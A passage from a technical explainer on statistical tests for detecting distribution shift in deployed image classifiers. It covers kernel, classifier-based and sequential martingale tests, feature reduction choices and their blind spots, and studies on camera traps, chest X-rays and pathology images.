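If 20 of the 999 shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 2.1%, and the operator raises an alarm. The similarities only need to be calculated once, but their number grows with the square of the number of images, so a pool of 1,000 images has 499,500 pairs. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues limited their kernel tests to 1,000 incoming images.

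#### Why power falls as features are added

The probability that a kernel test detects a shift depends on the number of features, even though the error in estimating MMD² does not. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that confusing these two quantities is part of the reason many researchers believed that kernel tests cope well with long feature lists.

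Another part came from simulations in which every added feature also shifted, so the total difference between the distributions grew with the number of features and the problem became easier. Reddi and colleagues propose instead holding constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that limits how well any test can tell them apart. In one simulation, they shifted the average of a single feature by one standard deviation and added features that did not shift. Power fell as features were added, at every bandwidth they tried. The median rule gave the highest power in that simulation, but larger bandwidths did better in another with a different distribution and kernel.

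This happens because extra features add chance variation to the distances between images. With one feature of variance 1, the average squared distance is 2 between images from the same set and 3 between images from different sets. With 100 features, the averages are 200 and 201. The shift still adds 1, but the typical chance variation between pairs has grown from about 3 to about 28. This makes the shift harder to detect with a kernel that depends on total distance. The problem is much worse with raw pixels, because most of them are irrelevant to any particular shift.

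### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Someone who can train a classifier to tell incoming images from reference images has shown that the two sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure for two sets of equal size:

1. Label every reference image 0 and every incoming image 1.
2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training part and a test part.
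3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the images have not shifted, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 500 images in each set and half of all the images kept for testing, the accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around 50%, and the test raises an alarm above about 53.7%. The power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives a 72% chance of an alarm if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, and an alarm is almost certain if it is 60%.

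Images used for training can't be used for testing. With 80% of the images in training, only 200 remain for testing, the alarm threshold rises to 55.8%, and the power at a true accuracy of 55% drops to 41%. A larger training set increases power only if it improves the classifier enough to make up for the smaller test set. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) therefore considers these tests unsuitable for small datasets, and adds that counting right and wrong answers also reduces power. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 99% counts the same as one that gives it 51%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the predicted probabilities instead, which approximates the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

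A trained classifier, unlike a fixed kernel, can learn to ignore uninformative features. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, tested this by adding pure-noise features to one feature that had shifted. Classifier tests had about as much power with 400 features as a test that sorted images into bins had with four features.

The classifier trained to tell incoming images from reference images can also help the operator see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues rank the incoming images by how confidently this classifier assigns them to the new set. If the top twenty all show droplets on the lens, the operator knows to clean it. But the classifier will use any difference it can detect, including the date that many cameras print at the edge of the frame. The operator has to crop out such marks before running the test, or it will raise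 an alarm every day.

### What goes wrong in a live stream

All three tests, in their standard form, assume that the images within each set are independent draws, which isn't true of pictures taken in bursts. Suppose that each set of 500 images consists of 50 bursts of ten frames, as in the Borneo survey, and that the frames within a burst are identical, which is the extreme case. Each set then holds only 50 independent observations. Even with no shift, the typical Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the sets is about 0.16, well above the threshold of 0.086 for 500 images, and the test would raise a false alarm more than nine times in ten. Real frames differ a little, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Climate researchers have the same difficulty with weather records, in which one day resembles the next. Lanzante's *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence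 of serial correlation* studies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the related Kuiper's test for such data.

The simplest remedy is to keep one frame from each event, meaning one visit by an animal or group. To use all the frames, the operator can run a permutation test that moves whole events between the sets. Frames within each shuffled set are then as similar to one another as in the real sets, which raises the threshold. This also works for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a classifier test, each event must also stay on one side of the split between training and test images.

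Sometimes even the event is too small a unit to shuffle. All the images from one day share the same weather and water, so an operator who wants to know whether this week differs from last week may have to shuffle whole days. With only three days from each week, the p-value cannot fall below 10%, however large the shift. Six days can be split into two sets of three in 20 ways, but MMD² stays the same when the two sets swap places, so there are only ten distinct results.

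Daily and seasonal cycles can set off alarms that are statistically correct but give the operator no new information. For example, a test that compares July images with a reference set from the whole year will raise an alarm every July. A better reference set contains images from the same camera, taken at the same hours and in the same weeks of an earlier year, with infrared night images kept separate from daytime ones. This requires at least a year of images and leaves fewer of them for each comparison. An early spring will still set off an alarm, which may well be useful to an ecologist.

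Repeated testing adds more false alarms. An operator who tests every day at the 5% significance level can expect about 18 false alarms a year, and will more likely than not have one within two weeks. For streams, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest grouping the images by hour, day or month and correcting for the number of tests. With 500 images in each set, correcting for 365 daily tests as well as 32 features raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.120 to 0.162. The correction also requires the operator to decide in advance how many tests to run.

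### Tests that run continuously

Sequential tests let the operator check after every image and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Many of them track the wealth of an imaginary bettor, who starts with 1 and, before each image arrives, bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the wealth is a martingale, meaning that on average it neither grows nor shrinks. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so a test that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

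Conformal martingales test for a shift using the ranks of image scores. The system calculates one score per image, such as the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when that output is spread over many classes. It then ranks each new image's score among earlier scores. Without a shift, all ranks are equally likely, whatever the distribution of the scores. The software package *nonconform*, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), includes a martingale that grows when unusually many images have extreme ranks.

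In the classical version, each new image joins the comparison set for later images. After a shift, this set slowly fills with shifted images, so later shifted images look normal. Newer methods keep the reference set fixed, but this makes the ranks of new images depend on one another. If the reference scores happen to be a little low, every new image tends to rank a little high, and a bettor who ignores this dependence would profit even without a shift.

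Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve this by calculating the exact probability of the next rank. The n reference scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. Nobody knows what share of images belongs in each gap, but a gap that has already received many images is probably a wide one. If the gap with rank j has received Nⱼ images so far, the probability that image number t falls into it is

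πⱼ = (1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t)

Their algorithm also needs a function h that says which ranks to bet on. To detect scores that move up or down, they use h(u) = u − 1/2, where u runs from 0 for the lowest rank to 1 for the highest. The wealth M and a running total A start at 1, and the bet λ and all the counts start at 0. For each new image:

1. Find its rank R, which is one plus the number of reference scores that are no higher than its own.
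2. Calculate the probability πⱼ of every rank.
3. Calculate the surprise Z = h((R − 1)/n) − Σ πⱼ h((j − 1)/n), the value of h for this image minus its expected value.
4. Multiply the wealth M by 1 + λZ. If M is at least 1/α, raise the alarm and stop.
5. Set g = Z/(1 + λZ), add g² to A, and add one to the count for rank R.
6. Set the next bet to λ + 4.5g/A, cut back if necessary to between −b and b. The limit b is the smaller of 1 and 0.75 divided by the largest size that Z could take for the next image.

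If there are 99 reference images and the lens fogs up so badly that every new image scores above all of them, the first new image leaves the wealth at 1 because the bet is still zero. Its surprise of 0.5 raises the next bet to the maximum of 1. The wealth then rises to 1.50 at the second image and 2.23 at the third, and passes 20 at the ninth.

A test that uses h(u) = u − 1/2 misses a shift that pushes scores towards both extremes equally. Kuang and Xia use h(u) = |2u − 1| − 1/2 for such cases. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can run both tests and average their wealth, and the same limit on false alarms still holds.

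#### Results on image streams

Kuang and Xia tested their method on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with artificial corruptions. With 20 clean reference images, the method detected 80% of the strongest corruptions within 28 incoming images. A classical martingale needed 176. The conditional conformal martingale, an earlier method with a fixed reference set, did not reach 80% within 5,000 images. With 50 reference images, Kuang and Xia's method needed 20 incoming images, the classical martingale 40 and the conditional conformal martingale 94.

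In these tests the corruption began with the first image, but a field camera may work normally for months first. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, placed up to 8,000 clean photographs before the corrupted ones. A bettor who bets throughout the clean period loses money and has to win it back after the shift. Their method divides the starting wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each holds its share in cash until then, so a bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the shift, the median detection delay was 51 images for their method and 245 for the conditional martingale.

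Both papers use the conditional martingale as a baseline, so their figures do not show which of the two new methods performs better. In theory, Liu and colleagues' method is better suited to late shifts, because its guaranteed delay grows with the logarithm of the length of the clean period, while Kuang and Xia's grows roughly with the square root.

Collecting more incoming images cannot make up for a small reference set. Even an endless stream would reveal only the new distribution and add no information about the old one. Kuang and Xia calculate the highest power that any test can have if it limits false alarms for every possible distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve and shift by 0.3 standard deviations, this maximum is 68% with 50 reference images and practically 100% with 500.

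Both methods assume independent images, and the photographs in both experiments were unrelated to one another. A camera trap can take several related photographs of one event, so the operator should feed in only one score per event. A change of season also counts as a shift. To avoid seasonal alarms, the operator can start a new test each month against reference images from the same month, and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the twelve tests. Each test then raises an alarm at a wealth of 240 instead of 20.

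Operators who want to know the size of a change can use a confidence sequence, which is a running interval for a quantity such as average blur. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout monitoring, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one chosen moment, so operators can check the sequence as often as they like. The alarm goes off when the interval for the new images no longer overlaps the one for the reference set.

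### Finding out which kind of shift occurred

An operator who knows that the images have changed still doesn't know whether to adjust the counts for a new mix of species or to clean the lens. Maia Polo and colleagues developed DetectShift to separate these cases. It measures every kind of shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero for identical distributions, and uses the fact that the total splits in two ways:

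KL(x,y) = KL(y) + KL(x|y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

The first split divides the total shift into class-frequency shift and appearance shift. The second divides it into a change in the overall mix of images and a change in the label a given image would receive. In the worked example from the first section, the class mix went from 90:10 to 50:50, so KL(y) is 0.51. If the total were 0.70, appearance shift would account for the remaining 0.19.

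DetectShift estimates the total, KL(x,y), by training a classifier to tell deployment data from training data using both the image and its label. The classifier's odds estimate how much more common each combination of image and label is in deployment, and the average logarithm of these odds over held-out deployment images estimates KL(x,y). A classifier trained on the images alone gives KL(x) in the same way. KL(y) is calculated directly from the class frequencies, and subtracting KL(x) or KL(y) from KL(x,y) gives the other two. A permutation test, with different shuffling for each kind of shift, shows whether each estimate could be due to chance.

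| Change | Compared between training and deployment | Labels from deployment | How DetectShift simulates "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shift | P(x,y) | Needed | Shuffles all images between the sets |
| Mix of images | P(x) | Not needed | Shuffles all images between the sets |
| Class-frequency shift | P(y) | Needed | Shuffles all labels between the sets |
| Appearance shift | P(x\|y) | Needed | Shuffles only within each class |
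| Label for a given image | P(y\|x) | Needed | Draws new labels from a model of P(y\|x) |

Shuffling within each class preserves the class frequencies of both sets, so a bloom of one species cannot be mistaken for a change in appearance. The test for P(y|x) is the least reliable because its false-alarm rate depends on how well the model predicts the labels.

Without labels from deployment, only the test on P(x) is possible, and it cannot distinguish a bloom from a dirty lens. The images to be labelled have to be chosen at random, because labelling only the interesting ones would change the class frequencies in the sample. When labels are scarce, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the unlabelled images and then using its single output in place of the image once labels are available.

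DetectShift was tested on two collections of photographs by changing only the class frequencies. It correctly reported a change in every distribution it checks except P(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, unless the change in frequencies was very small. When handwritten digits from a second source were gradually mixed into a collection, it correctly reported a change in appearance but none in class frequencies. Each photograph test used about 30,000 labelled images, and each step of the digit test used 3,100. A monitoring project with a few hundred labels, and three or four images of its rarest species, will have much less power to detect a change in how that species looks.

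Martingales can also distinguish between kinds of shift in a stream. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) includes one that compares each image only with others of the same class. It detects a change in P(x|y), or appearance shift, although the paper calls this concept shift. *WATCH* (2025) describes weighted martingales that test for a change in P(y|x), and an additional martingale on the images alone that helps distinguish this from an extreme change in the mix of images. These methods need a label for each image they compare, so they are better suited to a production line where inspectors check parts every day than to a camera trap where an expert labels the images months later.

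DetectShift also assumes that everything in the deployment data could have occurred in the training data. A species new to the site breaks this assumption and puts a zero in the denominator of the ratio that the method relies on.

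## Reducing images to a few features before testing for a shift

Tests for shift lose power when they compare many features, so monitoring systems usually reduce each image to a few numbers before testing. The choice of reduction determines which changes the test can detect, so two operators who run the same test on the same images can reach opposite conclusions if they reduce the images differently.

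### The common reductions

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues compared several methods of reducing small images, including some from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and most of the methods reduced these 3,072 values to 32.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs training images but no labels. It subtracts the average image x̄ and finds the direction w₁ in which the training images vary most. A direction here is a list of 3,072 weights, one for each number in the image. The second direction has to be at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on up to the 32nd. A new image x then yields 32 numbers, of which the first is

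z₁ = w₁ · (x − x̄)

For CIFAR-10, the 32 numbers retain about 80% of the variance.

Sparse random projection also multiplies the image by lists of weights, but it doesn't fit them to any images. A random number generator draws the weights once, and most of them are zero. With D numbers going in and K coming out, each weight is

- +√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)
- −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)
- 0 otherwise

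where v = √D. (The paper prints v = 1/√D, but this would give probabilities above 1.) For CIFAR-10, v is about 55, so each of the 32 outputs adds or subtracts about 55 of the 3,072 values. The method is faster than PCA, and images that were far apart usually remain so.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder φ turns the image into 32 numbers, and the decoder ψ tries to rebuild the image from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image as small as possible:

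‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖²

Monitoring requires only the encoder, which, unlike PCA, isn't limited to weighted sums. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder, whose encoder keeps its random starting weights. This encoder resembles a random projection, except that its first three layers apply small filters across the whole image and so combine neighbouring pixels.

Finally, the monitored classifier can itself reduce the images, without another network. It converts each image into one probability per class, or ten numbers for CIFAR-10. An operator can compare these probabilities between the reference set and the incoming batch, or compare only how often the classifier predicts each label.

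Whatever the reduction method, the reference images in the test should be different from the images used to fit the reduction. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their reductions on training images and compared validation images with incoming ones. This is especially important for classifier outputs, because networks are usually more confident about images from their own training set. Comparing training images with new ones could therefore raise an alarm even if nothing had changed.

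### The argument for testing the classifier's outputs

A shift may make the classifier less accurate, which seems a poor reason to trust its outputs. But Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that even an inaccurate classifier can reveal a change in class frequencies. They call the method black-box shift detection because it uses only the classifier's outputs. With p for training, q for deployment and ŷ for the label that the classifier assigns, the argument has three premises:

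1. Images of each class look the same in deployment as in training, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Only the class frequencies may change.
2. Every class that occurs in deployment also occurred in training.
3. The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. The entry Cᵢⱼ of this matrix is the share of images of class j that the classifier labels as class i.

The classifier calculates its label from the image alone. If images of a class look the same as before, it must therefore assign each label to them as often as before, which means that q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). The matrix C then describes its errors in deployment as well as in training. The share of images that receive label i in deployment is

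q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ q(y = j)

The same equation holds for training with p in place of q. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in label frequencies = C × change in class frequencies

Under the three premises, the frequencies of the classifier's labels change if and only if the class frequencies change, because an invertible matrix maps only a zero change to zero. The operator can therefore test for a change in the class frequencies by testing the label frequencies, which require no human labelling.

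The classifier in the first section's worked example labels 5% of class A images and 70% of class B images as B. The share of images labelled B is therefore 0.05 + 0.65 × P(B), which is 11.5% when B makes up a tenth of the images and 37.5% when it makes up half. The test only needs different mixes to give different figures, which they always do here, so it doesn't matter that neither figure is the true share.

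A classifier that labelled 30% of each class as B would fail the third premise, because the share labelled B would be 30% whatever the mix of classes. With more than two classes, the premise can fail because of a single pair. If the network cannot tell two species of duck apart, one can replace the other without changing the label frequencies. In such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead of labels, or merging the confused classes. They also propose using the matrix's smallest singular value, which operators can estimate before deployment, to measure how close the matrix is to failing the premise. When they trained a network for longer, both this value and the power of the test increased.

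An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, tested the method by removing some of the fives from the training and validation images. With half of the fives gone, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the outputs of a small network had more power than a kernel test on the images, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels.

In field data the first premise often fails, because classes also change in appearance. Even then, a real difference in the distribution of outputs always means that the images have changed, because images with the same distribution as before would produce the same distribution of outputs. However, images can also change without affecting the distribution of outputs.

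### Blind spots

Suppose researchers describe each picture of a moth by two unrelated features, brightness with a variance of 9 and the size of a wing spot with a variance of 0.04. If PCA reduces the two features to one, it keeps brightness, which accounts for 99.6% of the variance. If the average spot size then increases by 1, it shifts by five standard deviations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on spot size would detect this more than nine times in ten with five images in each set. But the reduced feature has the same distribution as before, so a test on it could not detect the shift with any number of images. Putting both features on the same scale first would not solve the problem, because any single weighted sum of two features stays the same when they shift in one particular direction.

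Testing classifier outputs can miss the opposite kind of shift. If the two species of moth differ only in their wing spots, a good classifier bases its output on the spots and gives brightness no weight. Its output changes when the spots grow, but stays the same when a faulty exposure setting shifts brightness by five standard deviations.

Two changes can also cancel out. In the worked example, the classifier labels 115 of 1,000 images as B when 100 of them show B. If the number of B images doubles to 200 and the classifier recognises only 37.5% of them, it again labels 115 images as B. A test on label frequencies would miss both changes, but the probabilities the classifier assigns to each class might still reveal them.

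The other reductions also discard information. With the sparse weights described above, about 56% of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 image have zero weight in all 32 outputs, so a change confined to those values doesn't affect the outputs. A trained autoencoder may drop a thin scratch, because reproducing it hardly lowers the training error.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated blind spots of both PCA and classifier outputs in two published networks for chest X-rays. The last layer of each network multiplies a list h of 1,024 features by a table of weights W and adds constants:

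z = Wh + b

If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, the outputs z stay the same. The layer has 18 outputs, but seven of them have practically no weights, so 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions have no effect on any output. The researchers took the direction in which the features vary most, removed the part that affects the outputs, and added what was left to the features of 2,000 images, at three strengths in each network. A kernel test on 64 principal components of the features detected the change in all six cases, while the same test on the five outputs chosen for the study never did. They then constructed a change that affected neither those five outputs nor the 64 components, and the test on the components missed it in all six cases.

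These changes were artificial, but ordinary alterations to the images had similar effects. The researchers applied ten kinds of alteration, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, each at three strengths. In a typical case, only about 13% of the change in the features, measured by squared length, lay in directions that could affect the five outputs. With 200 images in each set, the test on the principal components raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised an alarm about as often as expected by chance.

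### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know which reduction works best over a wide range of shifts. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, left the validation images as they were, and changed the test images in ten ways:

- noise at three strengths
- rotation, displacement and enlargement at three strengths
- small changes calculated to mislead the classifier, known as adversarial changes
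- removal of images from one class
- that removal combined with moderate rotation, displacement and enlargement
- restriction to a single class, with the same moderate alterations

They varied the share of images affected, usually 10%, 50% or 100%, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. They ran either a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number, with the Bonferroni correction, or a single kernel test on all the numbers together. The table shows how often the tests detected a shift at the 5% level, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

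| Reduction | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | Separate tests, 10,000 images | Kernel test, 100 images | Kernel test, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 36% | 54% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| PCA | 36% | 54% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Sparse random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
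| Classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

In the separate tests, the classifier's output probabilities did best at every sample size, detecting 70% of the shifts with 1,000 images. The other reductions did hardly better than raw pixels, so cutting an image to 32 numbers gained almost nothing by itself. The probabilities need ten tests instead of 32, but this lowers the threshold for each test by only about 8% and is unlikely to explain a lead of 14 points or more. A more likely reason is that the classifier had learned from its training labels which differences between images matter. Much of the advantage depends on keeping the probabilities, because a test on the predicted labels alone detected only 46% of the shifts with 1,000 images.

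The order was different in the kernel tests, where the untrained autoencoder came first at every sample size and the output probabilities came last at 1,000 images. The best reduction therefore depends on the test used with it. An operator who reads that classifier outputs work best and then runs a kernel test on them could lose most of the benefit.

The averages are a poor guide to how often the tests detect any particular shift. With 1,000 images, the separate tests on the output probabilities detected 97% of the strongest rotations, displacements and enlargements, but only 10% of the weakest noise, and using 10,000 images did not improve the result for noise. They detected the removal of images from one class, the kind of shift for which Lipton and colleagues developed their argument, only 40% of the time, partly because some of these shifts were tiny. Removing a tenth of the images from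 one of ten classes lowers its share from 10% to about 9%, a drop roughly as large as the chance variation in a sample of 1,000 images.

All the methods had difficulty when only some of the images changed. With 1,000 images, the separate tests with their best reduction detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one in ten. The kernel test with its best reduction detected 78% and 44%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual unusual images may work better in such cases. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated these simulations with other tests and found that adversarial changes were the hardest to detect when they affected few images.

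Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used views from 0° to 175° as the reference images and views from 180° to 355° as the incoming ones. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. The tests even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This did not seem to affect accuracy either.

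### Chest X-rays around the arrival of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a naturally occurring shift in 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. An autoencoder reduced each image to 512 numbers, and a classifier that reports 14 findings reduced it to 14 numbers. The researchers ran kernel tests on each set of numbers separately and on both together.

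To track the arrival of COVID-19, researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. When there were too few patients, they extended the period. The combined test detected a shift when the first wave began and another when it ended, both with some delay. The new disease brought an unusual pattern of findings, and at the same time people with other illnesses were staying away from hospital.

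Throughout this time, the classifier's average AUROC hardly moved. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance is a poor substitute for monitoring the images. This is true of AUROC, but AUROC is an especially insensitive measure because it stays the same when a finding becomes more or less common, if nothing else changes. AUROCs for single findings varied more than the averages did. A program extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so a stable AUROC did not show that the classifier worked well on COVID-19 patients.

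In a second set of experiments, the researchers added extra patients of one kind to the incoming images, with 4,000 images in each set. The combined test detected an addition of 5% for patients aged 18 to 35, but only detected patients over 65 or inpatients when the addition reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size mattered as much as it had in *Failing Loudly*. When the extra patients were men, the p-value fell below 5% at an addition of 40% with 4,000 images, but never fell below 10% with 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

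The classifier's outputs were nearly as sensitive as the combination and usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone. In the kernel tests in *Failing Loudly*, by contrast, both autoencoders did better than the outputs. The kind of change may explain the difference. Young patients and inpatients tend to have different illnesses, so adding them changes how often the 14 findings occur, which the outputs are designed to record. The study did not test PCA or separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, so it cannot confirm the main ranking from *Failing Loudly*.

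### When features do better than outputs

Hospitals also replace scanners, which changes the images without changing the patients. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared tests on outputs with tests on features for both kinds of change, using chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They ran separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs. For the features, they reduced the last layer of an encoder to 32 principal components and ran a kernel test. They repeated each experiment 200 times with new random samples.

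Tests on the classifier's outputs were much better than tests on features at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but much worse at detecting changes in the mix of scanners. With 250 mammogram examinations of four images each, the test on the outputs detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while the tests on features detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. The test on the outputs also detected fewer than 5% of the shifts in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, which is no better than a test at the usual 5% level would do by chance. Detecting pneumonia requires little information about the scanner or the patient's sex, so the outputs of a classifier trained for that task contain little of it.

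These results limit two conclusions from *Failing Loudly*. First, classifier outputs ranked first in that paper across a mixture of simulated shifts, but in a monitoring system the ranking depends on what is likely to change. Classifier outputs suit monitoring a lake where the main concern is a bloom, but are a poor choice for a camera whose lens gets dirty. Second, an autoencoder with random weights did very well in that paper, but a network with random weights was the weakest option for detecting new scanners. Although the two networks had different designs, operators should probably not rely on an untrained network for large images with subtle changes.

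More informative features can also reduce the number of images needed to detect a shift. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only land-use classes that the collections shared. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the smallest network, ResNet-18, on one of the new collections, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer. The researchers used the inputs to the final layer as features and tested them for a shift in batches of only 16, 32 or 64 images. On the ResNet-18 features, one version of the Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift reliably even with 16 images, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance needed larger batches.

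Such small batches would suit a drone that has to react during a flight. But the new collections differ from the old one in location, camera and resolution, which makes them much easier to tell apart than images from two different weeks at the same site. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm. A detector that raises too many alarms would score well on this measure, so the results don't establish which detector is best. Results also differed between networks and collections, which is a reason to try a detector on unchanged images from the site before relying on it.

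### Large shifts without a loss of accuracy

Foundation models provide richer representations, which make shifts easy to detect but do not show whether the shifts affect accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a foundation model trained on 1.6 million pairs of tissue images and texts. The model turns each image into 512 numbers and compares them with the representations of two short descriptions to decide whether the image shows a tumour. Guan and Zhou left the model unchanged and used tissue images from three hospitals, which all had the same type of scanner, as the reference set. The incoming data were images from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner.

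They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured each batch's distance from the reference set. To make the distances comparable, they divided each one by the average distance of batches drawn from the reference set. The table gives the results.

| Measure | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | about 25 times the baseline | about 25 times the baseline |
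| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times the baseline | about 270 times the baseline |
| Change in AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

Both hospitals' images had clearly shifted, but the model got much worse at only one of them. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the normal spread of the features, was twice as large at the hospital where performance improved slightly, so an operator who judged danger by the size of the shift would have focused on the wrong hospital. Even a shift of 25 times the baseline need not be serious, because the baseline is very small. A batch of 5,000 images drawn from the reference set differs from that set only by chance.

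The model's outputs were more informative. At the first hospital, the predicted probabilities of a tumour moved towards 50%, and at the second they remained well separated. Guan and Zhou therefore recommend monitoring the model's confidence as well as its inputs. But each hospital's 20 batches came from one scanner and one laboratory, so the study compares only two shifts, too few to show how reliably confidence separates harmful shifts from harmless ones.

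Badea and colleagues had more cases, although theirs were artificial. They used each monitoring signal to predict how much an alteration would worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. They tested these predictions on kinds of alteration, and on a network, that they had not used to fit them. Predictions based on the change in the average output probabilities had a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm from the other alterations. The signals based on PCA did no better than that guess. Keeping more components raised the share of cases that triggered an alarm, from 92% with 16 components to 98% with 256, but did not reliably improve the predictions.

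This advantage of outputs over features is partly built in, because the Brier score is calculated from the same output probabilities. The kernel distance on the principal components, however, best predicted the loss in AUROC. Both networks missed the preset quality threshold, an AUROC of 0.75, with scores of 0.733 and 0.714. But feature alarms also failed to track changes in the outputs in two other networks with better scores. There, the test on the features missed all six changes designed to move the outputs, while the test on the outputs detected the four larger ones. Monitoring features alone can therefore produce many alarms for harmless changes and still miss a change in the labels.

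### Monitoring outputs and features together

Since tests on outputs and tests on features miss different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues use both. They run one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class probability and one kernel test on the features, and correct for the total number of tests. For a classifier with 33 classes, adding the kernel test lowers the error rate allowed for each test only from 0.152% to 0.147%, so the other tests lose almost no power. The kernel test's p-value comes from a permutation test, which needs at least 680 shuffles because with fewer the p-value cannot fall below 0.147%.

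The combination can also help to identify the kind of shift without labels from deployment. After an alarm, the procedure continues as follows:

1. Estimate the class frequencies in the incoming batch from the classifier's probabilities.
2. Draw a new reference set with those class frequencies.
3. Repeat the test on the features. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the alarm to class-frequency shift.
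4. If the difference remains, appearance has changed. Repeat the test on the outputs as well. If the outputs differed before step 2 and no longer do, the class frequencies have also changed. Otherwise, attribute the alarm to appearance alone.

DetectShift, described in the previous section, needs labelled images from deployment to separate these cases. The procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues does not need these labels, but its estimate in step 1 is valid only if each class looks the same as before. If a new scanner made healthy lungs look cloudy and the classifier reported more pneumonia, step 1 would overestimate how common pneumonia is. The test on the features in step 3 should still detect the new scanner, but step 4 might report an increase in pneumonia that never happened. A small random sample of labelled images would show whether pneumonia had become more common.

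A person still has to find out what changed, and the choice of features affects this too. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021), Olson, Nguyen and colleagues asked 60 people to compare two sets of portraits and name the differences, such as more smiles or more hats. The program showed each selected portrait beside similar ones from both sets. It measured similarity for half of the participants with features from a network trained on ImageNet, and for the other half with features from another network, trained to estimate how much more common each kind of image was in one set than in the other. With the second kind of features, 13 of 15 participants noticed the increase in smiles, compared with 6 of 15 with the ImageNet features. For hats and facial hair, the two worked about equally well. Groups of 15 are small, but the result gives operators a reason to train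 a separate network after an alarm, even if they used a fixed representation to raise it.

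## Flagging single images that do not fit the training data

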